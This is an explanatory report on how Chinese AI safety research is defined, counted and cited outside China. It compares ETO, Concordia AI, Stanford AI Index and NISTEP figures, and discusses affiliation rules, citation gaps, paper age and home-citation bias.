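# Citation and reuse of Chinese AI safety research outside China

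## What counts as a Chinese AI safety paper, a citation and reuse

AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and keep them from causing harm. It covers everyday technical problems, such as working out why an image classifier made a mistake, and tests of whether the most advanced models could help someone build a weapon. Researchers in the United States publish the most English-language papers on the subject, followed by researchers in China. Chinese groups also release datasets and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that anyone can download.

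It is harder to establish how much laboratories and academics outside China use this work. No published table shows which countries cite which in AI safety alone. The available evidence consists of average citation counts, studies of citation between countries across AI as a whole, and the documents in which developers list their training data. All of these depend on how the person counting defines a safety paper, a Chinese paper and a use of one.

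### Broad and narrow definitions of AI safety

The main public count of safety papers comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *How we define AI safety tools*, ETO defines AI safety research as work on making sure that AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes robustness (whether a system copes with malicious or unfamiliar inputs), explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human values, monitoring, and user training. ETO excludes philosophical arguments about what fairness means, most work on privacy, research agendas, and the use of AI to solve safety problems in other fields, such as crime prevention. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the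 notable clusters of papers.

ETO trained a classifier to identify safety research among millions of articles. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its database, the Merged Academic Corpus, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of the same articles, and the two sets of judgements agreed 75% of the time. The team then wrote 83 rules of thumb, most of them matches on keywords or dates, used them to label a larger set of articles automatically, and trained a statistical model on those labels. In a check against human judgements, about 73% of the articles the model tagged as safety research were tagged correctly, and the model found about 80% of the safety research articles.

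More than a quarter of ETO's "AI safety" papers are therefore probably about something else, and ETO calls its numbers estimates. These errors matter most for comparing countries if they affect some countries more than others, for instance if the model wrongly tags ordinary computer vision papers and one country publishes more of those. ETO gives error rates only for the whole set. CSET publishes its classifiers' labels for works in OpenAlex, a large open index of research, so outsiders can look up individual papers. In principle, someone could combine these labels with citation records to build the missing table of who cites whom.

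Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise (as described by its staff member Kwan Yee Ng in *AI Policy in China*), counts far fewer papers. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) covers only "frontier" risks, meaning those from highly capable general-purpose models and from specialised systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. In 2024 Concordia set the threshold for general-purpose models above GPT-3 but below GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The Chinese term 人工智能安全 means both AI safety and AI security. Concordia used the first meaning and excluded topics such as the theft of model weights and the physical security of data centres. It acknowledges that its frontier rule excludes many safety-relevant papers on smaller models, but it accepted this to give the dataset clear boundaries.

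ETO would count a paper showing that a few stickers on a stop sign can make a driverless car's image classifier read it as a speed limit sign, because malicious inputs of this kind are among the first topics on its list. Concordia would leave the paper out because a traffic-sign classifier is not a frontier model.

Concordia's narrower set does not seem to fall entirely within ETO's broader one. Concordia lists a paper by a team involving the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, on whether large language models can detect deepfakes. ETO's rules appear to exclude it because it applies AI to a problem outside AI, although deepfakes are arguably a harm from AI themselves.

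ETO's *AI safety* page lists 6,772 papers with an author in China for 2019 to 2024, or about 1,100 a year. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) gives a much smaller count for frontier papers from Chinese institutions, about 18 a month in 2024, or a little over 200 for the year. This narrower field has kept growing, and EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia counted 57 papers in April 2026 alone. Papers that recent have had little time to collect citations. Concordia's dataset also starts only in April 2023, and its published figures count papers and research groups, not citations. Citation figures for "Chinese AI safety research" therefore come from broad counts such as ETO's, and they probably reveal more about robustness, bias and explainability than about the control of very advanced models.

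*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* drew the boundary differently, using a language model to sort every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. It classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as safety papers. This method avoids journals of uneven quality but misses safety research published elsewhere.

### Which papers count as Chinese

Nearly all such counts assign papers to countries by where an author works, regardless of where the author was born. ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, the website that presents these figures, gives the example of a professor who moves from the University of Texas to the University of Tokyo. Her earlier papers still count as American, and her later ones count as Japanese. By the same rule, papers that a Chinese citizen writes while working at Stanford count as American.

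Joint papers are harder to assign to a country. Suppose researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and at Stanford write a paper together. ETO applies an "any author" rule, so the paper counts once for China and once for the United States, and all its citations go into both countries' averages. A "first author" rule counts the paper only for the country of the first author's university, so the other university's contribution isn't counted.

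The choice of rule also affects how much foreign interest there appears to be. If the Stanford co-author later cites the joint paper in a paper written only at Stanford, the any-author rule counts this as an American paper citing a Chinese one, even though the researcher is citing their own work. A first-author rule removes some of these cases, but it also hides real Chinese contributions to papers led from abroad. Neither rule is wrong, but figures based on different rules are not comparable.

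Concordia uses a looser rule that includes papers with a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors", which leaves room for judgement. To identify the leading research groups, it looks at the end of the author list, where senior researchers in the field usually appear. A group qualifies if at least one member is among the last two or three authors on at least three frontier safety papers.

Companies are hard to classify under any of these rules. Concordia's 2024 list of key Chinese groups includes the Responsible AI team of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but according to a note in the same report, researchers based in the United States did ByteDance's safety work. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, included one of the team's papers, on "unlearning" (making a model forget part of what it learned), in a list of the best safety papers of 2023. It is debatable whether this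 counts as Western recognition of Chinese research. Concordia's list also includes Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory of an American company.

ETO generally takes an organisation's country from a public registry of research organisations, and it does not link a company's branches to their parent. A paper from a company with offices inside and outside China can therefore be counted as Chinese or not, depending on which registry entry the software matches to the author's address. Hong Kong papers may also be counted differently, because Concordia includes work led from the University of Hong Kong, while ETO's database may list Hong Kong separately from China.

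Some papers are missing from the country figures because the data has no usable affiliation for them. ETO has no country for 28% of the distinct organisations in its database. It has been filling these gaps, and its *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes an October 2025 clean-up that added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and lowered some publication counts. ETO's country shares from before and after that clean-up therefore do not form a consistent series.

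### Work published only in Chinese

ETO's figures cover only articles with an English title or abstract. A Chinese-language article with an English abstract can qualify, but many such articles are missing from the database. It draws on three very large research indexes (The Lens, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex) and two smaller sources, and many journals published in China appear in none of them. Earlier versions had better coverage, but ETO reports that it and many other organisations outside China have since lost access to the Chinese sources.

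A database that omits a Chinese journal also omits the journal's citations, for example to English-language papers from Tsinghua. Chinese papers therefore have more citations than these databases show, and the missing ones come mostly from inside China. The omission affects counts of Western citations much less, because nearly all the Western papers that would cite Chinese work are in English and already in the database. So the measured gap between domestic and foreign citations of Chinese work is likely to be too small.

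### Citations and other kinds of use

A citation is an entry in one paper's reference list that points to another paper. Databases count these entries regardless of why the author made them, and the reasons vary widely.

The weakest kind of citation is a passing mention. An American survey of attacks on chatbots might cite a Tsinghua paper once, in a string of fifteen references, to show that the topic is active. A researcher can cite a paper this way after reading only its abstract.

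A comparison requires more attention to the cited work. A team presenting a new safety benchmark might include a table comparing the benchmark's size and list of harms with those of SALAD-Bench, a benchmark from Shanghai AI Laboratory with questions on biological and chemical harms, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. The new benchmark would exist without SALAD-Bench, which serves as a point of comparison.

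Reuse means training on, testing with or extending another group's dataset, benchmark, code or method. For example, a team might test its own model on SALAD-Bench's questions, or use BeaverTails, a dataset from Peking University, to train a guard model, which classifies prompts or answers as harmful or harmless. Reuse is better evidence of influence than a mention, because the later work depends on the earlier work in a way that others can check.

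Researchers can also build on an idea without reusing any files. Concordia describes a preprint from Microsoft Research Asia and the International Digital Economy Academy that started from Constitutional AI, a method from the American company Anthropic that uses a written list of principles to train a model. The preprint proposed a library of safety guidelines to combine with the user's input. Here the influence runs from the United States to China. This kind of influence may go deeper than the reuse of a dataset, but it is the hardest to count, because someone has to read both papers and it is hard to distinguish from extending a method.

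A citation index counts each of these cases as one citation, so passing mentions can make a paper seem more influential than it is. The index can also understate influence because it misses reuse that doesn't appear in a reference list. For example, a company may name a training dataset only in the document it publishes with a new model or on its code page, and ETO's database is limited to papers, preprints and similar works.

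Using a Chinese AI model does not in itself count as reusing Chinese safety research. Researchers around the world run experiments on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, because they can download many of its versions and examine their internal workings. A British group that tests whether Qwen will explain how to make a poison is applying its own safety methods to a Chinese product. The group will probably cite Alibaba's technical report, and a count of all citations to Chinese AI papers would include that reference, but the group has taken nothing from Chinese safety research. It would be reusing that research if it adopted a safety-training technique from the report. Similarly, when a Tsinghua group and the company RealAI tested how well Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V withstood manipulated images, their choice of models did not show that they had drawn on American safety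 work.

### The main Chinese producers

Five institutions come up repeatedly, including Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), a national network of state research institutes. Peking University's alignment group, around Yang Yaodong, works on training models to follow human preferences and social values, and it produced BeaverTails. Tsinghua has several separate teams, including Huang Minlie's group on conversational AI. In ETO's broad count, Tsinghua ranks second in the world, behind Carnegie Mellon, and CAS ranks third. Zeng Yi, one of the better-known Chinese voices on AI governance, works at CAS.

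Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed institute that publishes benchmarks, including SALAD-Bench and FLAMES, which tests for Chinese values such as harmony as well as ordinary harmlessness. The laboratory co-authored roughly one in ten Chinese frontier safety papers, according to Concordia's 2026 count as reported by EconoTimes. Concordia has worked with the laboratory on managing frontier risks, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, so it is not a fully independent source. The language processing group at Fudan University, also in Shanghai, publishes safety papers on unlearning, watermarks for machine-written text, and the risks of models that can operate external tools.

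## How often Chinese safety papers are cited compared with American ones

Chinese AI safety papers have about a quarter fewer citations on average than American ones, but they are nearly as likely to rank among the most cited safety papers of their year. These figures come from the Research Almanac, cover 2019 to 2024, and use ETO's broad definition of AI safety. They include citations from a paper's own country, so they do not show how many come from abroad.

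| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, 2019–2024 | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Average citations per paper | 48.1 | 35.5 |
| Highly cited papers | 1,643 | 916 |
| Highly cited papers as a share of the country's papers | 13.9% | 13.5% |
| Average citations per highly cited paper | 235.3 | 171.8 |
| Average citations per remaining paper | 17.9 | 14.2 |
| Growth in yearly output, 2019–2024 | 66% | 365% |

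ETO publishes the counts, the growth rates and the averages for all papers and for highly cited ones. The percentages of highly cited papers and the averages for the remaining papers can be calculated from these figures.

China's citation average is typical of countries that publish many safety papers. Among the ten countries with the most safety papers, it ranks fifth, after Australia (50.9), the United States, Canada (39.8) and the United Kingdom (37.8, only 2.3 more than China), and ahead of Germany (32.3), France (32), Japan (26.9) and Italy (25.5). A comparison between China and "the West" would therefore depend heavily on which Western countries it included.

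### Where the gap lies

ETO defines highly cited papers as the 10% with the most citations in each publication year. It ranks safety papers against other safety papers, not against AI research as a whole. The countries' published counts and percentage shares fit this definition, since they imply about 56,000 safety papers in total, about 5,600 of them highly cited.

Of American papers, 13.9% are in the top tenth by citations, compared with 13.5% of Chinese papers. At the American rate, China would have had 941 highly cited papers, 25 more than it had. Both countries can exceed 10% because the rate for other papers is lower. It is about 4% for Indian papers, and papers for which ETO has no country are probably obscure and have few citations.

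The averages differ more because they depend on how many citations each paper has, and a small number of papers have most of them. Multiplying the number of American papers by their average citation count gives about 569,000 citations, of which the 1,643 highly cited papers have about 387,000, or 68%. The same calculation for China gives about 240,000 citations, of which the 916 highly cited papers have 157,000, or 65%. Divided by each country's total number of papers, the citations to highly cited papers add 32.7 to the American average and 23.2 to the Chinese average. This difference accounts for 9.4 of the 12.6 citations between the two averages, or about three-quarters of the gap.

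Highly cited Chinese papers have 27% fewer citations than highly cited American ones, and the remaining Chinese papers have 21% fewer than their American counterparts. The percentages are similar, but the gap in number of citations is far larger among highly cited papers. A typical Chinese paper has about 14 citations, compared with about 18 for a typical American one.

Joint papers count for both countries, which probably makes their citation rates look more alike than they are. CSET found that US-Chinese collaborations made up 24% of both countries' highly cited AI papers in 2019. This figure covers all of AI, and the Almanac gives no equivalent for safety. If a similar share applied, about 220 of China's 916 highly cited safety papers would have an American co-author. Chinese papers without one might then reach the top tenth less than 13.5% of the time. Leaving out joint papers would probably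 change the American rate less, because the same 220 papers are a smaller part of the American total.

### How the age of the papers affects the averages

A paper from 2019 has had five more years to collect citations than one from 2024. This affects the comparison because a larger share of the Chinese safety papers are recent. China's yearly output of safety papers rose by 365% between 2019 and 2024, while American output rose by 66%.

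An invented example shows how this affects the figures. Countries A and B have each published 200 papers, and researchers everywhere like both countries' papers equally well. In each country, nine in ten papers receive 5 citations a year and the rest receive 55, an average of 10. Half of A's papers date from 2020 and half from 2023, while one-tenth of B's date from 2020 and the rest from 2023. The citations are counted in 2025, when the older papers are five years old and the newer ones are two.

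| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from 2020 | 100 | 20 |
| Papers from 2023 | 100 | 180 |
| Average citations per paper | 35 | 23 |
| Highly cited papers as a share of the country's papers | 10% | 10% |
| Average citations per highly cited paper | 192.5 | 126.5 |

B's papers average a third fewer citations than A's, both overall and among highly cited papers, even though B's papers are just as popular. But the share of papers that are highly cited is identical, because each paper is compared only with others from the same year. The real figures follow the same pattern. The United States and China have nearly equal shares of highly cited papers, but China's average citation counts are lower both overall and among those papers.

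The real growth rates allow a rough estimate of how much of the citation gap comes from the papers' age. If output grew steadily in each country, about 55% of the Chinese papers appeared in 2023 or 2024, compared with 40% of the American ones, and the average Chinese paper is about half a year younger. If every paper also collected citations at the same constant rate until the end of 2025, age alone would put the Chinese average about 15% below the American one. The actual gap is 26%, so age could explain somewhat more than half of it. The true share could be higher or lower, since papers do not collect citations at a constant rate and output may not have grown steadily.

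The age of a country's papers does not explain every low citation average. India's output grew by 1,481%, faster than China's, and its papers average only 13 citations. If their age were the only reason, Indian papers would still rank in the top tenth of their year by citations about as often as other papers. They do so much less often, so something else must also lower their average. Chinese papers do reach the top tenth about as often as others. This comparison does not measure how far above the threshold they land, and American papers may still make up more of the field's few very highly cited papers.

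NCSES, the US government's statistics agency for science and engineering, adjusts citation counts for subfield and publication year, so that the world level is always 1.00. It requires at least two years of citations before it scores papers as highly cited, and its recent figures include no such scores for papers published after 2022. ETO's averages include papers from 2023 and 2024, when probably more than half of the Chinese papers appeared. ETO warns that its data for the latest two years may be substantially incomplete, so it has probably missed some of the newest citations too.

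The best method would be to compare American and Chinese papers from the same year. CSET's public safety labels would make this possible, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### Universities

Tsinghua had 145 highly cited safety papers from 2019 to 2024, more than any other institution. Carnegie Mellon had 126 and Google had 119. A larger share of Tsinghua's papers than Carnegie Mellon's also ranked in the top tenth by citations, although Tsinghua's papers averaged 56.5 citations compared with 90.3 for Carnegie Mellon's.

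| | Papers | Highly cited papers | Share highly cited | Average citations, highly cited | Average citations, remaining papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 646 | 126 | 20% | 365.7 | 23.6 |
| Tsinghua | 588 | 145 | 25% | 162.9 | 21.7 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 83 | 17% | 211.3 | 18.5 |
| Stanford | 445 | 93 | 21% | 246.1 | 24.9 |
| Google | 363 | 119 | 33% | 540.0 | 33.4 |

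Tsinghua's and Carnegie Mellon's papers are cited almost equally outside the top tenth, but Carnegie Mellon's highly cited papers average more than twice as many citations as Tsinghua's. A few exceptionally popular papers could account for this gap. If five of Carnegie Mellon's 126 highly cited papers had about 5,000 citations each, the other 121 would average about 174, close to Tsinghua's 163. The Almanac publishes only averages, which are not enough to tell whether this happened. Tsinghua's papers may also be newer, as Chinese papers generally are.

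The American lead in average citations depends partly on Google, whose papers make up about 3% of the American total and average 199.5 citations. Without them, the American average would fall from 48.1 to 43.3, which would close more than a third of the gap with China. Leaving out Tsinghua's papers would lower the Chinese average only from 35.5 to 33.5. Because Google raises the American average, a researcher at an ordinary American university should not expect 48 citations for a safety paper.

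Tsinghua's average is also slightly above that of Georgia Tech (53) and about twice that of the Technical University of Munich (27.5), both among the ten institutions with the most safety papers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences averages 50.9, close to Georgia Tech's figure.

### Companies

Chinese companies' safety papers are cited more than the national averages would suggest. Alibaba averages 77.9 citations per safety paper and Tencent 73.6, slightly more than Meta's 70.5. Baidu averages 63.1, a little above Nvidia (61.2) and Amazon (59) and well above IBM (45). Only Google and Microsoft, at 99.7, are clearly ahead.

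If none of their papers are joint, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu together have 363, the same number as Google. Their papers average about 73 citations each, compared with 199.5 for Google's.

These company averages are less reliable than the national ones because they come from fewer papers. One more paper with 1,000 citations would raise Meta's average by about 7.5, enough to match Alibaba's. The count of 124 papers for Meta may also omit some that its researchers published under another affiliation, such as Facebook AI Research.

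The ten companies with the most papers include Bosch, a German engineering group, with 93 papers, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The list therefore provides little evidence about the American laboratories that specialise in the most advanced models.

### Why ETO's three editions do not form a trend

ETO has published these figures for three overlapping periods, and they seem to show a sharp decline in American influence. American authors' share of the highly cited safety papers fell from 58% in the first edition to 44% in the second, *Still a drop in the bucket*, and 30% in the third. China's share fell from 20% to 18% and then 16%.

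| Period | Safety papers | American share of all papers | Chinese share of all papers | American share of highly cited papers | Chinese share of highly cited papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

Much of the American decline must come from changes in the data. In the second edition, 30% of about 45,000 papers were American, or roughly 13,500. The current edition replaces 2018 with 2024, which should have raised the total because American output was growing, but the total fell to 11,829. ETO must have removed American papers from the database, stopped classifying them as safety research, or stopped assigning them to the United States.

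The most likely cause is the October 2025 clean-up of authors' affiliations, although ETO has not published a breakdown of its effect on American safety papers. In the same update, ETO stopped using Web of Science, a commercial index, and lost about 7% of its publications. That loss would reduce 13,500 American papers to about 12,600, still more than the current figure. ETO also found that the loss was fairly even across regions and fields, so it should have had little effect on the percentages.

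Missing affiliations also distort the percentages. When ETO has no country recorded for a paper, the paper counts towards the world total but not towards any country's share. In the current edition, the ten largest producers account for at most 57% of all safety papers, and the rest come from smaller producers or have no recorded country. If the number of papers with no country grows, every country's recorded share falls even if no country publishes less. China's true share could therefore have risen while its recorded share stayed at 12%.

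The American share of highly cited papers fell relative to Europe's in the second edition, but ETO noted that the difference might not be meaningful because the numbers were rough estimates.

Comparing the two countries within each edition is safer, because the same method applies to both. Dividing a country's share of highly cited papers by its share of all papers gives the rate at which its papers reach the top tenth. For American papers the rate was about 14.5% in the first edition, 14.7% in the second and 13.9% in the current one. For Chinese papers it was about 16.7%, 15% and 13.5%. The earlier figures are imprecise because of rounding, and the Chinese rate in the second edition could have been anywhere from 14% to 16%. Even so, Chinese papers were ahead of American ones in the first edition and not far behind in any other.

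The decline in the Chinese rate might be real, since many of the new papers come from less experienced groups when output more than quadruples. It could equally be a side effect of the revised affiliations, for instance if ETO now identifies the country of many obscure Chinese papers that it previously left unassigned.

### Responsible AI papers at leading conferences

Newer figures suggest that China has overtaken the United States in the number of "responsible AI" papers accepted at major AI conferences. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts these papers at six conferences: four on AI or machine learning in general (AAAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS) and two on ethics and fairness (AIES and FAccT). In 2024 the conferences accepted 322 such papers from China and 788 from the United States. In 2025 they accepted 812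 from China and 394 from the United States.

These figures measure how much researchers publish. An uncited paper counts as much as one with a thousand citations, so the Chinese lead is not evidence that researchers elsewhere read or use the work. The lead does indicate some quality, because reviewers at selective conferences accepted each paper.

Responsible AI also differs somewhat from ETO's category. It includes privacy and data governance, the subject of 248 of the 2025 papers, whereas ETO leaves out most work on privacy. Security and safety is the largest topic, with 641 papers, though a paper can belong to more than one topic. Stanford HAI finds candidate papers by searching for keywords such as "adversarial attack", "fairness" and "interpretability", but also "fraud detection" and "causality". People then check the papers found with the most ambiguous keywords, and a language model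 checks the rest.

The reversal is so abrupt that part of it may not be real. The American count fell by exactly half in a year when the total number of responsible AI papers rose 19%, from 1,278 to 1,521. Stanford HAI calls the change sharp but consistent with China's overall lead in AI publications and citations.

Its country figures have changed between editions before. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gave 669 American and 268 Chinese papers for 2024, while the newer report gives 788 and 322. Both editions give a total of 1,278 papers for that year, so Stanford HAI probably changed how it assigned papers to countries or found affiliations it had previously missed. It does not explain how it assigns them. Revisions of about 20% would not erase China's lead in 2025, but a larger change in how Stanford HAI handled the 2025 papers might have contributed to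 it.

The United States is still ahead over a longer period. The 2025 edition counted 3,158 American and 1,100 Chinese papers from 2019 to 2024, a ratio of nearly three to one. The ratio in ETO's figures for the same years is less than two to one. Chinese researchers seem to have published a larger share of their work outside these six conferences than American researchers did, at least until 2025.

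If the surge in 2025 is real, it will probably lower China's average citations in the next edition of the Almanac. Hundreds of new Chinese papers would enter the calculation with very few citations, even if researchers were citing them as quickly as American papers of the same age.

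## How much of the citation count comes from inside China

ETO's average citation counts, 35.5 for Chinese safety papers and 48.1 for American ones, include both domestic and foreign citations. Suppose two Tsinghua papers have 40 citations each, with 36 of the first paper's citations coming from Chinese groups but only 6 of the second's. Both papers add the same amount to China's average, although researchers abroad cited the first 4 times and the second 34 times.

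The count of highly cited papers has the same weakness, because ETO ranks papers by all their citations. A Chinese paper could reach the top tenth of its year with no foreign citations if enough researchers in China cited it.

### Home citation rate and home reference rate

Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, use two measures to separate domestic from foreign citations. The home citation rate describes who cites a paper:

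$$\text{home citation rate} = \frac{\text{citations from the paper's own country}}{\text{all citations from papers with a known country}}$$

The home reference rate describes what the paper itself cites:

$$\text{home reference rate} = \frac{\text{references to work from the paper's own country}}{\text{all references to papers with a known country}}$$

For example, a Tsinghua paper might list 40 references. The database records a country for 36 of them, and 18 of those are Chinese, so the home reference rate is 50%. Later, 25 papers cite it. The database records a country for 20 of them, and 13 are Chinese, so the home citation rate is 65%.

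Only researchers in China affect the home reference rate of Chinese papers, but the home citation rate also depends on researchers elsewhere. If foreign researchers stopped citing Chinese work, the home citation rate for new Chinese papers would be 100%, even if nobody in China changed their citation habits.

Deng and colleagues compared China with the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and India across all the sciences. Of the five, China gets the largest share of its citations from its own researchers, above 50% and rising. The share of references in Chinese papers that go to domestic work has also risen, but only to near the American level. China's high share of home citations therefore reflects a relative lack of citations from abroad, rather than Chinese researchers citing domestic work more than American researchers do.

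### What share of citations is domestic

The best figure for AI comes from CSET, which studied the most-cited 5% of AI papers. In the 2010s, the Chinese papers in this group received 35% of their citations from outside China, and therefore 65% from inside it. Their foreign citations rose steadily during that decade. American papers still received more foreign citations, which CSET attributes to closer ties between the United States and other leading producers of AI research.

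The most detailed figures cover the natural sciences as a whole and come from Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government research institute. Its *科学技術指標2024* (Science and Technology Indicators 2024) covers papers from 2020 to 2022 that were among the 10% most cited in their field and year. Chinese papers in this group received 62% of their citations from China, while American papers received 24% of theirs from the United States. NISTEP divides joint papers between countries, so a paper from one Chinese and one American institution counts as half a paper for each.

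For papers from 2000 to 2002, the domestic shares were much closer, at 40% for China and 34% for the United States. NISTEP counted citations up to the end of 2023, so the older papers had more than twenty years to be cited and the newer ones at most four. The 40% therefore includes many citations from recent years, when China already published a very large number of papers. The share may have been lower soon after the older papers appeared.

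Science Japan's *Research paper status of major countries* (2025) reports NISTEP's next set of figures, for papers from 2021 to 2023. China's domestic share had risen to 67%, and the American share had slipped to 23%. These are averages, and individual papers varied widely. In 40% of China's top papers, at least 80% of the citations were domestic. Twenty years earlier, the most common domestic share for a top Chinese paper was between 30% and 40%, as it was for American papers.

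About 40% of China's top papers, or 29,297 a year, get at least 80% of their citations from inside China. Excluding them leaves about 44,000 a year, which is more than the US total of about 35,000 a year in 2020–2022.

NISTEP also repeated its ranking for 2020–2022 using only citations from American papers. With citations from all countries counted, China had 64,138 top-cited papers a year and the United States had 34,995. With only American citations counted, the United States had 98,510 and China had 24,833, which was still second in the world and nearly three times the British total. But China publishes so much that these papers are only about 4.6% of its output, a rate similar to Japan's (4.5%) and South Korea's (5.3%) and far below the United Kingdom's (13%).

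Murakami and Igami (2025) argue that the growth of research in China and the Global South has changed what it means for a paper to be in the top 10%. Their argument also applies to ETO's finding that Chinese safety papers are highly cited almost as often as American ones. ETO has not published that comparison without domestic citations.

### An estimate of foreign citations per safety paper

No one has published the domestic share of citations for safety papers. Applying NISTEP's shares to ETO's averages gives a rough estimate of the foreign counts. If 38% of citations to Chinese safety papers and 76% of citations to American ones came from abroad, the average Chinese paper would have about 13 foreign citations and the average American paper about 37.

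| Where the citations come from | Share for top Chinese papers, natural sciences | Share for top American papers, natural sciences | Illustrative citations per Chinese safety paper | Illustrative citations per American safety paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 62% | 24% | 22.0 | 11.5 |
| China | – | 28% | – | 13.5 |
| G7 countries, except own | 14% | 18% | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| Other OECD countries | 10% | 17% | 3.6 | 8.2 |
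| Global South | 12% | 10% | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Elsewhere | 2% | 2% | 0.7 | 1.0 |

On these assumptions, Chinese safety papers would have 26% fewer citations than American ones overall but 63% fewer from abroad. Much of the gap in foreign citations would come from Chinese researchers, who supply more of the citations to top American papers than American researchers do. Researchers in the Global South would cite the two countries' papers about equally often.

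The rows for the G7 and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, are the closest to "Western" use. Together they total between 8 and 9 citations for a Chinese paper, including any from the United States. An American paper would have about 17 from the same groups, even without those from the United States.

Other published shares give similar results. CSET's 35% and NISTEP's newer figure would both mean about 12 foreign citations per Chinese safety paper. A larger uncertainty is whether safety research resembles the sciences NISTEP studied.

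One reason to doubt these estimates is that China publishes 27% of all papers in NISTEP's data but only 12% of the safety papers in ETO's. With fewer Chinese safety researchers to cite each other, the domestic share of citations may be below 62%, and the average Chinese safety paper may have more than 13 foreign citations. The United States publishes a larger share of safety papers than of all papers, so its domestic share may be above 24%, and its average safety paper may have fewer than 37 foreign citations. Both differences would narrow the gap in foreign citations between the two countries.

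However, many papers that cite safety research are about other areas of AI, where China is a much larger producer. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that China publishes more AI papers than the United States. Those papers could raise the domestic share of citations to Chinese safety work.

NISTEP's shares also cover only top papers, whereas ETO's averages cover all papers. This probably matters less, since about two-thirds of citations to safety papers go to highly cited ones. The difference in publication types may matter more. NISTEP uses journal articles and reviews from Web of Science, while safety researchers often publish at conferences or post preprints, which may reach foreign readers more easily.

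Papers with both Chinese and foreign authors complicate the estimate further. According to CSET's *Studying tech competition through research output*, 33% of the papers that Chinese researchers wrote with foreign co-authors between 2010 and 2022 were highly cited, compared with 10% of their other papers. These figures cover all fields. NISTEP's *我が国の研究活動の国際化の状況* (2025), a presentation on international research, reports that about a quarter of Chinese papers in 2019–2021 had a foreign co-author. The two sources together imply that roughly half of China's highly cited papers had a foreign co-author.

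ETO's average for China includes citations that foreign co-authors and their colleagues give to joint papers. If safety research follows the same pattern, papers written entirely in China probably get fewer foreign citations than the average Chinese safety paper.

### How often a large country would cite itself by chance

A country's domestic share of citations depends partly on how much it publishes, so a high share does not prove that researchers favour their own country. If everyone chose references at random and China produced 60% of the world's papers, about 60% of the citations to Chinese papers would come from China, while a country that produced 1% would have a domestic share of about 1%. As China's share of the world's papers grows, its domestic share of citations should rise even if its researchers pay no attention to nationality.

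Deng and colleagues tried to remove this effect of size with a null model, a randomised version of the citation network. They used about 45 million articles and reviews published between 1980 and 2025, connected by more than 1.8 billion citations. They assigned each paper to the country of its first author's first-listed institution and calculated the real home citation and home reference rates.

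They then shuffled the citations, keeping the publication years of the citing and cited papers fixed. For example, a 2020 paper from Beijing might cite a 2015 paper from Shanghai, while a 2020 paper from Boston cites a 2015 paper from Berlin. After a swap, the Beijing paper cites the Berlin one and the Boston paper cites the Shanghai one. Each citing paper still has the same number of references, and each cited paper still has the same number of citations.

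After many such changes, any preference for domestic work has disappeared, so the shuffled network shows the home rates expected if nationality played no part. Deng and colleagues repeated the shuffling ten times to obtain these expected rates, then divided the real rates by them. A result above 1 means that researchers cite domestic work more often than expected by chance.

In an invented example of the calculation, papers published worldwide in one year make 1,000 citations to papers published in another year. A large country's papers make 400 of these citations and receive 300. Both totals include the 180 citations that go from one of the country's papers to another.

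| | Observed | Expected by chance | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home reference rate | 180 of 400 = 45% | 300 of 1,000 = 30% | 1.5 |
| Home citation rate | 180 of 300 = 60% | 400 of 1,000 = 40% | 1.5 |

The large country's papers receive 30% of all citations, so after shuffling they would make up about 30% of every country's references, including the large country's own. They also make 40% of all citations, so about 40% of the citations to any country's papers would come from them. For the large country's citations to its own papers, both real shares are one and a half times as high.

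A small country's papers might make 20 citations and receive 20, including 3 from home. Both of its home rates would be only 15%, but 2% would be expected by chance, so its ratio of actual to expected would be 7.5. By this measure, the small country has a much stronger home bias, although its raw rates are far lower.

### Whether China's home bias is unusual

Deng and colleagues compared five countries and found that all had ratios above 1 for both home citations and home references. China's home citation ratio was comparatively low and had been falling. Its home reference ratio had also fallen over the past decade and a half, while those of the other four countries were stable. The researchers conclude that China's home bias is no stronger than that of other large producers and that its science is becoming more international. Two of the three researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

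The ratios appear only as graphs, but NISTEP's figures allow a rough check, using a country's share of world papers as an estimate of its expected home citation rate. This is much cruder than shuffling the citation network because it ignores publication years and the length of reference lists.

| | Home citation rate, top papers | Share of world papers | Observed-to-expected ratio | Odds compared with chance |
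|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 62% | 26.9% | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| United States | 24% | 15.0% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| United Kingdom | 8% | 3.4% | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Germany | 10% | 3.7% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| India | 19% | 4.2% | 4.5 | 5.4 |

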